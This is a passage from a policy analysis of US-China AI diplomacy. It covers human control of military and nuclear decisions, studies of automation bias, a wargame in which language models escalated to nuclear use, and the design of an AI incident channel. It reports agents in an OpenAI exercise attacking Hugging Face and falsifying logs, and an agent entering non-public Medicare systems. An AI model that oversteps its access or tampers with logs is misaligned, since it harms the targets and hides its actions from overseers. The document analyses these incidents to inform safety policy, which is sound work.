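Parallel readouts are quick, and in September they let both governments publish without settling the name. The governments would have had to settle it for a joint text, but the English and Chinese versions of a joint text may still not quite match. In the English version of the 1979 communiqué that established diplomatic relations, the United States "acknowledges" China's position on Taiwan, while the Chinese version uses a verb closer to "recognizes". The two governments still disagree about what Washington conceded. For words about risk, parallel readouts are probably good enough if officials first agree on the key sentences in both languages.

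### What the words are worth

Sceptics point out that such words bind nobody. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks they may be the most the relationship allows. The closeness of the race and Trump's remarks support his view. After the September summit, Trump put the American lead at a year or more and said of sharing with China, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News. Given these views, he can agree to talk about risk but is unlikely to agree to much that would reduce the lead. Talks can also do some harm if officials point to them as progress and put off harder work.

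Supporters reply that a dialogue creates an agenda, puts an official in charge and gives both sides a text to cite. American and Chinese officials now have a named dialogue they can point to when asking for a minister's time. A Chinese academic assessment of the May summit (Fudan University, 2026) found that it had moved AI into "a more pragmatic framework" and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists, was more guarded, describing the "uncertain promise" of the channels announced in May.

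The record supports the guarded view. The Woodside promise led to a single meeting, and the promise of May 2026 has led to only one confirmed meeting so far. A second meeting would be better evidence that the words have an effect, because a first mostly shows that two leaders told their officials to hold it.

Some later signs would be stronger than others:

- Both governments announce a second round and say who attended.
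- The two sides publish an agenda that names at least one hazard, or agree to compare particular testing methods.
- A regulator in either country cites the shared text in a new rule or standard.
- An official uses the text to ask the other government for something specific, and gets an answer.
- The dialogue meets again after a serious quarrel over chips or tariffs.

The last would be the most convincing, because continuing to talk would then be politically damaging. Another warm statement from a leader would add very little. The sign to look for at December's G20 summit is a sentence about guardrails that both governments publish in the same words.

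## Keeping humans in control of military decisions

The most precise AI commitment the two governments have made is about nuclear weapons. After Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, the White House wrote that they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary included the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The White House also wrote that both leaders want to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", but that wording is too vague for either government to violate.

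The Biden administration made human control part of its own nuclear policy in October 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment. Xi did so in November, although China had suspended nuclear arms control talks in July to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Because those talks were suspended and, as far as outsiders know, the Geneva talks on AI did not cover nuclear decisions, officials probably agreed on the pledge while preparing for the summit.

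The pledge was easy to make because neither leader wanted to give up the decision. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear strike. In China, the authority lies with the top leadership, through the military commission that Xi chairs. China's official policy is also never to use nuclear weapons first, and it has traditionally kept most of its warheads off its missiles, so its leaders have not planned to decide within minutes. This posture is changing. Asia Financial cites a Pentagon forecast that China will hold much of its arsenal at higher readiness by 2030, and the Pentagon also believes that China wants to be able to launch on warning of an incoming attack.

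The Lima commitment covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 American policy also kept a human involved in every action "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. A government could replace Petrov with an AI system and still comply with the Lima commitment, as long as a person gave the order to fire. "Informing" is therefore the most useful word negotiators could add to the commitment.

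The Shenzhen summit gave the United States and China an opportunity to address human control of military decisions. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirmed there that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and all three governments published similar versions of the text (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

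Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* also reports that the three leaders pledged closer cooperation on AI. Ozimek's list of the declaration's contents does not include this pledge, so Gulf News may have mixed in details from the separate talks between Trump and Xi. The promised nuclear dialogue would be a natural place to extend the Lima pledge, but Russia was not a party to Lima and would have to accept it first.

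### Three versions of one understanding

The wider claim, about military operations in general, is based on Bessent's CNBC interview, and no written text supports it. His words, as The Straits Times quotes them, amount to three different promises.

| Bessent's wording | A ship's gun fires at an incoming missile by itself | A person launches a campaign, then an AI system picks the targets |
|---|---|---|
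| "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Breach | Probably a breach |
| SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Allowed | Unclear |
| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Allowed | Allowed |

Both navies have had automatic guns of this kind for decades, so neither government can mean the first reading literally. The third reading is the safest but also the weakest, because leaders already decide whether to launch a major operation.

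Bessent said that the understanding had nothing to do with the competition in AI. That is plausible for the third version, which doesn't slow either military down, but much less so for the first, because a military that waits for a person to approve each decision may lose to one that doesn't.

### What a drafter has to settle

TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that the governments have yet to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough. Defining "major" by size would miss small operations that could start a war, such as sinking a destroyer with a single missile. Defining it by rank, so that an operation is major if it needs a minister's approval, would be easy to evade, because either government could let junior officers approve more operations.

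A list of targets works better. It could include the other side's armed forces, satellites and military command systems, where a mistaken attack would be most likely to escalate. It should not refer to the other side's "territory". Beijing counts Taiwan as part of China, so it would read the clause as an American concession on Taiwan, or refuse the clause if Washington added a reservation.

The drafter must then say what the person approves. Approving a whole campaign is easy to promise but would let software choose thousands of targets over several weeks. Approving every target gives the most control but takes the most time. A reasonable middle course is to approve each strike, meaning one attack on known targets in a known place within a set period.

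It also matters what a system does by default when the person overseeing it is confused, overloaded or cut off. A system that needs a person's approval won't attack without a response, but one that a person only monitors and can veto will, even though both "involve" a human.

A ban on advice from AI would be unrealistic, since both militaries want such advice and neither could check whether the other was using it. A drafter can still ask that the commander see the evidence behind a recommendation. It is also safer to describe what the person must do than to restrict "autonomous weapons", a term on which even Americans disagree, as Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, observes. A clause could read:

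> Before either side attacks the other's armed forces, satellites or military command systems, a commander must approve the attack. The commander will know the intended targets, see the evidence behind any AI recommendation, and have the authority and time to refuse. This does not apply to systems that intercept incoming weapons.

The words about time are the hardest to honour.

### Six minutes to decide

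Suppose that missiles will hit an air base in twelve minutes (an invented figure). The base's commander can strike back at the launchers, but only by giving the order early enough for crews to fire before the missiles land.

| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors detect the launch |
| 2 | An AI system identifies 40 launchers and recommends a strike on all of them |
| 8 | Last moment at which the commander can give the order |
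| 12 | The missiles land |

The commander has six minutes to review 40 targets, or nine seconds each. If a careful check takes three minutes, one person can check two targets and must approve the other 38 unchecked. The commander can still refuse the whole strike, but that means losing the aircraft on the ground because of a doubt there is no time to resolve. If the commander approves the strike, the software has in effect chosen at least 38 of the targets, even though a human formally approved all 40.

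Twenty trained officers working in parallel could check all 40 targets in six minutes, but militaries buy these systems partly to save staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes an American army corps that used the Maven Smart System, which identifies targets with AI, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. The corps needed about twenty people, while the older cell had relied on more than two thousand. The paper adds that in this year's war against Iran, the system reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

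Mistakes can have causes other than short reviews. Early reports from Gaza claimed that Israeli officers had only seconds to approve each target proposed by a system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the way Israel used Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders were willing to accept. If so, a rule about review time would have changed little, because people had deliberately set the standard of proof.

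### How people treat a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for it among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States and urban China. Participants had ten or seven seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they attributed it to an AI system or a human analyst.

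People with the least background in AI had about a 20% chance of switching after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a little more and 16% for those with the most. People with a little knowledge may therefore trust AI too readily, as the researchers had predicted. But switching was not necessarily a mistake, since half of the advice was meant to be right. The chance of switching was also roughly 3.5 percentage points higher in harder rounds.

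The follow-up by Kahn and colleagues did measure error. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

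This is encouraging evidence that military training helps, though the researchers can't show that training caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers looking at pictures for course credit, and an American sample is weak evidence of how Chinese officers would behave. Independent judgment was also easier in the experiment than at the air base, because participants made their own identification before they saw the advice, whereas a commander with nine seconds per target has no independent opinion to weigh against it. A military that took human control seriously could have officers record their own judgment before they see the advice whenever there is time.

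Distrust of AI can be as dangerous as trust in it. Both groups ignored correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, although some participants may have been confident in their first answer. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew rejected the result under stress. In 2003 too much trust in automation contributed to two accidents with Patriot air defence missiles, which killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to the crews' established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee a better decision, but it does give each government a person who can be held accountable for the decision.

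### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

An AI model's military advice matters more if the model tends to favour escalation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, act as leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 two-player games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

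At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear moves.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, and a rule that simulates accidents raised it to the maximum. Payne gave each nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of such an accident, and only the side whose action was escalated knew that the escalation was unintended.

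The most relevant result is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons more often when games had a deadline. Across the nine games without a deadline, it used them in 17% of those it played and never won. Across the twelve with a deadline, it used them in every game it played and won 75%. If models behave the same way when advising real commanders, one that seemed cautious in tests without a deadline could recommend escalation when a commander has no time to question it.

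There are good reasons to doubt that the result carries over beyond these games. The rules rewarded escalation, because the side that escalated further gained ground in proportion to the gap, and gaining enough ground won the game. The setting was based on the early Cold War, and Payne described one leader to the models as unpredictable and willing to take risks. He built the deadlines into particular scenarios and did not vary them separately, so other features of those scenarios may have caused part of the change. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistics and that newer models may behave differently.

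No humans played the same game, but Payne cites an earlier study by other researchers in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The evidence is strong enough to justify testing any model that advises commanders under time pressure, but not to estimate how likely such a model is to start a war.

### What each military allows and plans

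The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012, and the Biden administration revised it in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, but senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before fielding, with exemptions for some defensive systems. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

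American targeting doctrine is moving from human approval towards human monitoring. In April the Pentagon approved a revision that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The revision says a human initiates the action today. It adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

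New organisations will give these plans staff and money. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to expand the military's use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines to firm it up (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is consistent with what Bessent described, because people can launch and supervise drones, but it will make it much more urgent to settle which decisions they keep. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgment in military AI (Frudd, 2026). Congress has not passed either.

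China has endorsed human control in its diplomatic papers, but it defines the weapons it would ban narrowly. In a 2021 position paper, it urged governments to keep weapons under human control and people responsible for their use. In 2022 it proposed that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as weapons that are lethal, act without human intervention throughout the task, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five features to be banned, so an off switch would be enough to exempt it, and few armies would want a weapon without one.

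The doctrine of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) works against keeping humans in control. Chinese strategists expect "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI is used throughout command, intelligence and weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the PLA wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. He also warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. The Communist Party's insistence on controlling the army gives Beijing its own reason not to delegate too much to AI, though this safeguards decisions at the top better than a drone operator's choice of target.

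American military plans look more alarming than China's partly because reporters can get hold of them. The PLA publishes little about its operational rules, and a fair comparison of the two militaries has to account for that.

Neither government has done much to bind itself in wider forums:

- At the first summit on military AI, in The Hague in 2023, both endorsed a general call for responsible use.
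- In Seoul in September 2024 the United States endorsed a more detailed text and China did not. That text called for human control over nuclear weapons use, which Xi accepted in Lima two months later, so Beijing's objection was presumably to the forum or to other parts of the text.
- In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026 neither signed the closing declaration, which 35 of the 85 countries present supported.
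- At the UN, the United States voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, while China abstained. In 2025 Washington voted against a later resolution on the same subject and against one on AI in nuclear command systems.

Washington has also promoted its own declaration on responsible military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, as Kahn and colleagues note. China is not among them. The American votes of 2025 show that Washington now wants little from multilateral texts on military AI, but they don't prove that it has abandoned human control. A bilateral promise may be the only kind both governments will still consider.

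### A promise that nobody can inspect

Inspectors could count drones, but they could not tell by looking whether a person must approve each strike, because the same aircraft can fly with or without that requirement and a software update can remove it overnight. Records of past approvals would show more, but a government could forge them. Genuine records would reveal how its commanders make decisions and how fast they act, which an enemy would want to know. A promise to require human approval matters most in a war, when no inspector would be present.

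Under the compliance condition set out earlier, if cheating is almost impossible to detect, states are deterred only when they would gain almost nothing from it. Nuclear decisions come close to meeting that condition, because a leader who delegates the launch order to a machine loses control over the country's survival. But there may be exceptions. Payne cites experimental work suggesting that automated systems can make nuclear threats more credible because they reduce human control, which might appeal to a government that fears a first strike on its leadership. In conventional war, the gain from speed is clearer, so a strict promise to keep humans in control of every targeting decision would probably fail soonest in the fighting it was meant to govern.

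The 1972 convention on biological weapons is a discouraging precedent. It provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then built a very large secret weapons programme. The United States had already renounced such weapons in 1969, so the treaty required it to give up little. A promise that matches one country's existing policy is no evidence that the other country has the same policy.

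Believing the promise also carries a risk. If both governments say that humans approve every attack, each will assume that any attack by the other was deliberate, even though machines will still malfunction. In Payne's simulation, 86% of the games included at least one accidental escalation, which the opponent could not distinguish from a deliberate one. A commitment to human control is therefore safer if the militaries have a working crisis line and both sides understand that they should consider a claim of malfunction before retaliating.

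An unverifiable promise can still affect what officials do at home. An officer who objects to removing an approval step can cite the president's word, and a step that designers have to include early will be harder to remove later. These effects depend on officers and designers knowing about the promise. A remark on CNBC is unlikely to reach many PLA officers, and Beijing has published nothing that would tell them what Xi accepted.

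The most practical substitute for inspection is for each government to publish its rule on who must approve an attack on the other's forces and what that person must know. Outsiders could then compare the rule with each military's training manuals, exercises and purchases. This would not expose a secret order to ignore the rule, but it would make an open change of policy visible. The United States is moving away from publication. According to NDTV, the only edition of its targeting doctrine now available to the public is an outdated one from 2018.

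The Lima statement is worth keeping and extending to the systems that inform a nuclear decision. For other military operations, negotiators would do better to seek a written version of Bessent's narrowest sentence, along with published national rules, than a strict promise covering every target, which neither military intends to keep in combat.

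## Setting up a channel for AI incidents

The incident channel is meant to let one government warn the other before an accident involving AI looks like an attack. The only text both governments have published about it is one sentence from September 2026, in which they agree to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define "incident". The sentence also does not require either government to warn the other.

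On 20 September, Bessent told reporters that Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, The Straits Times reported. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes a system in which either government could swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. On that reading, neither government would have to reveal what it knows about the other's models.

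In mid-November, sources told Reuters that the mechanism was not yet working. The Shenzhen meeting that week produced no announcement that the mechanism had started, and nothing public had changed by early December. Negotiators still have to make nearly every practical choice.

### Two accidents from the summer of 2026

From 11 to 13 July, nearly 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, during an OpenAI safety exercise. According to VOA, the agents falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July but did not know who was behind it until at least the 20th, when OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

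In another accident, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of this until 10 September, 84 days later. According to EconoTimes, the agent had entered non-public parts of a service that reports Medicare statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records.

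Neither case involved China. In an article quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote that if agents had instead entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could have assured the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

### What counts as an incident

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that there are two categories of incident: accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel suits the first category well. It could also carry warnings about criminals or terrorists, because neither government has a reason to protect them. It is much less suitable for a government's own attacks, since no government will announce those in advance.

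Some dangerous events involve no intrusion. This spring, during the American operation against Iran, false intelligence written by an AI system brought Washington and Beijing close to war, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Neither government would willingly tell its rival about such an embarrassing failure. A commander who doubts an intelligence report could still ask the other side about it, so the channel should accept questions as well as warnings.

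A drafter also has to decide which government is responsible for a given system. Bessent's phrase about a country's own models could mean the country where a company trained the model or the one where someone is running it. Chinese companies publish many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Beijing can't know what people in Brazil are doing with them. The duty should therefore follow the organization that operates the system. A definition could read:

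> An incident is an event in which an AI system enters or disrupts a computer network without permission and without orders from any government. Each side is responsible for AI systems operated by organizations it regulates.

The word "regulates" avoids a dispute over Taiwan. A reference to each side's territory would reopen it.

### How serious is serious enough

Experts have suggested different thresholds for notification. Paul Triolo, the consultant, told VOA that one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects the two sides to focus on events that do serious physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital and forcing it to close. The two cases from this summer would be treated very differently depending on which threshold is chosen.

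| Threshold | An attack like the one on Hugging Face | An intrusion like the one at Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorized access by an agent (Triolo) | Notice | Notice |
| A threat to national security (the American proposal) | The sender decides | The sender decides |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Probably no notice | No notice |

The weakness of a harm threshold is that spying usually does no visible damage. An agent that quietly opens government files looks like a spy, so it could easily cause a crisis without ever reaching Chan's threshold. Triolo's trigger catches it, but it might also catch thousands of trivial events, because agents may try doors all over the internet. A threshold based on the kind of target is a workable compromise, and duty officers can apply it before anyone has counted the damage:

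> Each side will notify the other when an incident affects a government, military or critical infrastructure network, or when an AI system attacks any other network and conceals its activity.

Both accidents would have qualified, the Medicare one because of its target and the Hugging Face one because of the falsified logs. Incidents affecting hospitals and power grids should also have a faster procedure. Sisson said both leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems.

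### Making companies report

As Triolo pointed out, each government first needs its own companies to report accidents. Al-Sayed (2026) explains in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that this is harder than with nuclear weapons because governments own their missiles, but private companies build and run the most advanced AI models. Some of this year's intrusions came to light only because the companies reported them.

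Three sets of rules show what a reporting deadline can look like.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's emergency services office | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models, to the state | 72 hours |
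| China's cyber incident reporting measures, in force since November 2025 | Operators of networks that suffer an incident, to regulators | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other operators |

The Chinese deadlines are much shorter, but they mostly apply to victims, whereas the American ones apply to developers. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network, the Chinese government would probably hear from the victim within hours. The US government might not hear at all, because California is allowed to pass a report to it but doesn't have to. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American network, no Chinese deadline would clearly apply to the company that ran it.

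California's definition of a critical incident is also narrow. It mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, though it includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The falsified logs in July might qualify, but the Medicare intrusion almost certainly would not. A company could therefore comply with the law without ever reporting an agent inside a foreign government's network. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a company that might lose far more by admitting an accident.

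The channel needs a national rule in each country that requires developers to report incidents, with the same threshold that the two governments use between themselves. In the United States, that would take an act of Congress or a condition in federal contracts. China could extend its existing measures to AI developers by regulation, which is quicker, but it would still need a way to find out about failures that companies hide. Al-Sayed warns that a channel between governments could distract from the developer's responsibility. A reporting duty with real penalties would reduce that risk.

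### Who answers, and what a notice contains

Bessent and He Lifeng can negotiate the channel, but other people would have to staff it at all hours. The State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center already exchanges messages with a Russian counterpart around the clock, as Al-Sayed describes, and its staff could pass AI notices to specialists. Triolo expects the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

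The obvious American technical office for the channel is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. But Commerce also issues the chip restrictions that Beijing resents, so Chinese officials may hesitate to send the center details of their own accidents. China's national computer emergency team has the right skills, but Americans would assume that whatever it receives also reaches the security services. Routing messages through the State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry wouldn't remove either suspicion, but it would give each government a contact office with no part in the chip dispute.

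In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a coordinating group with subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity officials and industry. They would leave military AI in the physical world to existing defence communication lines. This division is sensible because an officer has to respond when a drone strays near a warship. Neither system would clearly cover a civilian agent that reaches a military network, however, so the duty officers on both lines need each other's numbers.

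A notice should be short enough to complete before anyone understands what went wrong. The example below is invented and assumes that the July attack hit a Chinese platform.

| Item | First notice |
|---|---|
| Sent | 20 July, 18:00 UTC |
| Event | AI agents run by an American company attacked a Chinese model-sharing platform from 11 to 13 July |
| Government role | No US agency ordered the attack or knew of it |
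| Current state | The company has stopped the agents |
| How to recognize them | Network addresses and account names that the agents used |
| Not yet known | Why the agents attacked; what they copied |
| Next message | 23 July, from a named duty officer |

The third and fifth items matter most. A government can check the addresses against its own records, but if it receives only a denial, it has to take that denial on trust.

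### How fast a notice can go

Investigators often need a long time to find the cause of an AI failure. It can take weeks, according to the *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works with American intelligence agencies. A notice that had to explain the cause would arrive too late to prevent a misunderstanding, so the first notice should report only what happened and whether it is still happening.

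A reasonable timetable would give a company 24 hours after it suspects an incident to tell its own government, and that government another 24 hours to tell the other side. While an attack is under way, both should call immediately. Updates could follow every three days, with a final report within 30 days of the end of the incident, the same period the Chinese measures allow.

These periods start when somebody finds out about an accident, so a short deadline doesn't help if nobody notices it. Companies would also have to record what their agents do on outside networks and have someone check the records, which costs money. The records need to be kept where agents can't change them, because in July the agents tampered with logs.

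### Keeping secrets out of the notice

Chan suggested that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of technical information that do not reveal sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. A sender can leave out the model's name, its task and how it was trained without making the warning less useful. A warning is much safer than an inspection because the sender chooses what the other side learns.

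The harder problem is whether to disclose the flaw that an agent used to get in. If many networks have the same flaw, describing it to a rival gives that rival a way to attack them. American officials have particular reason to worry because, since 2021, Chinese rules have required software and hardware makers to report newly discovered flaws to the industry ministry within two days. The sender could tell the software's maker first and give the other government only the signs of the intrusion, but the victim would then have to wait for a repair, even if a hospital were at risk. For critical infrastructure, the sender should accept some loss of secrecy and explain how to block the attack.

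Both governments should also promise to use notices only to manage the incident. Washington cannot promise that Congress or a private plaintiff will ignore a published notice, so the text should keep notices confidential unless both sides agree to release them.

### What happens after a notice

The duty officer who receives a message should confirm receipt within an hour, without needing a minister's permission. Confirmation would mean only that the message has arrived. The receiving government can then protect its networks and ask questions. Neither side will give up its right to respond to an attack, but both could agree to ask about a suspected attack through the channel before retaliating.

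*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes a formal incident report from the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge. A drafter should separate the two here as well, because otherwise a delegation could answer an urgent warning by offering to discuss it at the next meeting. The channel would carry urgent notices, and the AI dialogue could review each case afterwards, as Godek and Elmgren also propose.

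### If the victims had been Chinese

Suppose the July attack had hit a Chinese platform on the same dates. After discovering it, the platform would have had four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office, which would have had one more hour to tell Beijing if it rated the incident major. Beijing could have known by the 13th. It would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders and falsified logs, probably with a trail leading to American servers. This could have looked like the work of an intelligence agency.

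Washington would have had nothing to report, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. The first useful message would have been a question from Beijing about whether any American organization was running agents against the platform. The strongest reason to design the channel for questions as well as warnings is that the victim will often know about an incident first.

OpenAI traced the real attack four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. If a question from Beijing on 14 July had started a search that also took four days, the answer would have come on 18 July, two days earlier than it did. That is a guess, and two days is a small gain. The question would also have given Washington an early chance to say that it had not ordered the attack and was asking the companies about it. Beijing might well have doubted this, since American intelligence agencies do break into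 Chinese networks. But a denial followed within days by a list of addresses is more believable than one that comes after a public accusation.

The Medicare case depends on when OpenAI first knew, which the 84 days do not show. The table uses a hypothetical discovery date of 1 August and gives the last day a company could have told its own government under each deadline, if that deadline applied.

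| Deadline after discovery | The July attack, discovered on 20 July | The Medicare intrusion, if discovered on 1 August |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 21 July | 2 August |
| 72 hours | 23 July | 4 August |
| 15 days | 4 August | 16 August |

If OpenAI had discovered the intrusion on the invented date, even the 15-day rule would have produced a report 25 days before Canberra found out. If OpenAI instead discovered it on 9 September, no deadline would have made much difference. If the files had belonged to a Chinese ministry that found the intruder on its own, Beijing would have had weeks to conclude that the intruder was a spy, and a late American explanation would have sounded like an excuse.

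### What earlier lines can teach

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slow ordinary diplomacy was. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, recalls that the Soviet embassy in Washington had depended on a messenger to carry its telegrams to Western Union. American leaders used the hotline in the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and the two governments later used it dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks. The operators sent each other test messages every hour, so both sides knew it worked.

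Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, but they did not agree until 1971 to notify each other of nuclear weapons accidents and some planned missile launches. Ruhl recommends a similar agreement for AI incidents. The September sentence, if the United States and China carry it out, would give them the equivalent of the hotline but not of the 1971 agreement on when to use it.

The risk reduction centres of 1987 added routine contact, with staff exchanging standard notices under arms control agreements even when nothing is wrong. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents, which suggests that AI notices could begin as an addition to an existing system. But voluntary arrangements can lapse when relations collapse. War on the Rocks cites Russia's decision in 2023 to stop sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement.

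The record between Washington and Beijing is worse. The two have had a presidential phone link since 1998 and a military line since 2008.

- In April 2001, after an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, the US ambassador struggled for hours to reach a Chinese official who would speak to him. China held the crew for 11 days.
- In August 2022 China suspended a series of military and law enforcement dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.
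- In February 2023 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart on the military line about a Chinese balloon over the United States. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, writes that the PLA did not connect the call.

But the military line has worked at least once. In 2020 American officials learned that the PLA feared a surprise attack. According to Ruhl, General Mark Milley reportedly used the line to assure his counterpart that none was coming. In a crisis, Beijing seems readier to accept reassurance than to answer for something, though very few cases support this pattern. If it holds, an American warning about an American accident would probably get through, but an American question about a Chinese agent might go unanswered. An automatic confirmation would help, because silence would then clearly be a breach rather than an ordinary delay.

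Suspended talks can also resume. China cancelled maritime safety meetings with the United States in 2022, but they restarted in 2024, and the latest took place in Shanghai last month. Godek and Elmgren use these meetings as their model, arguing that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if it is regular, narrow in scope and useful to both. In *Before the first AI crisis*, an article from the Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. For the channel, this means exchanging routine notices about small events, so that its staff have experience handling messages before an urgent one arrives.

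Americans who have negotiated with China remain cautious about an AI safety dialogue. Kimmel, a former diplomat, asked seven of them to rate twelve possible topics. They gave only two a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. Six participants in unofficial dialogues were more optimistic about nearly every topic. A sample of thirteen people from one diplomat's network proves little, but the gap suggests that people who have watched such arrangements fail expect less of them.

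### Three objections

Leaders may mistake silence on the channel for good news. As this summer showed, a company can take a week to recognize its own attack, and a government can learn of an intrusion after 84 days. The agreement should therefore state that the absence of a notice proves nothing, and neither government should relax its own defences because the channel exists. These steps reduce the danger, but officials who have promised their leaders a safety mechanism may still be tempted to oversell it.

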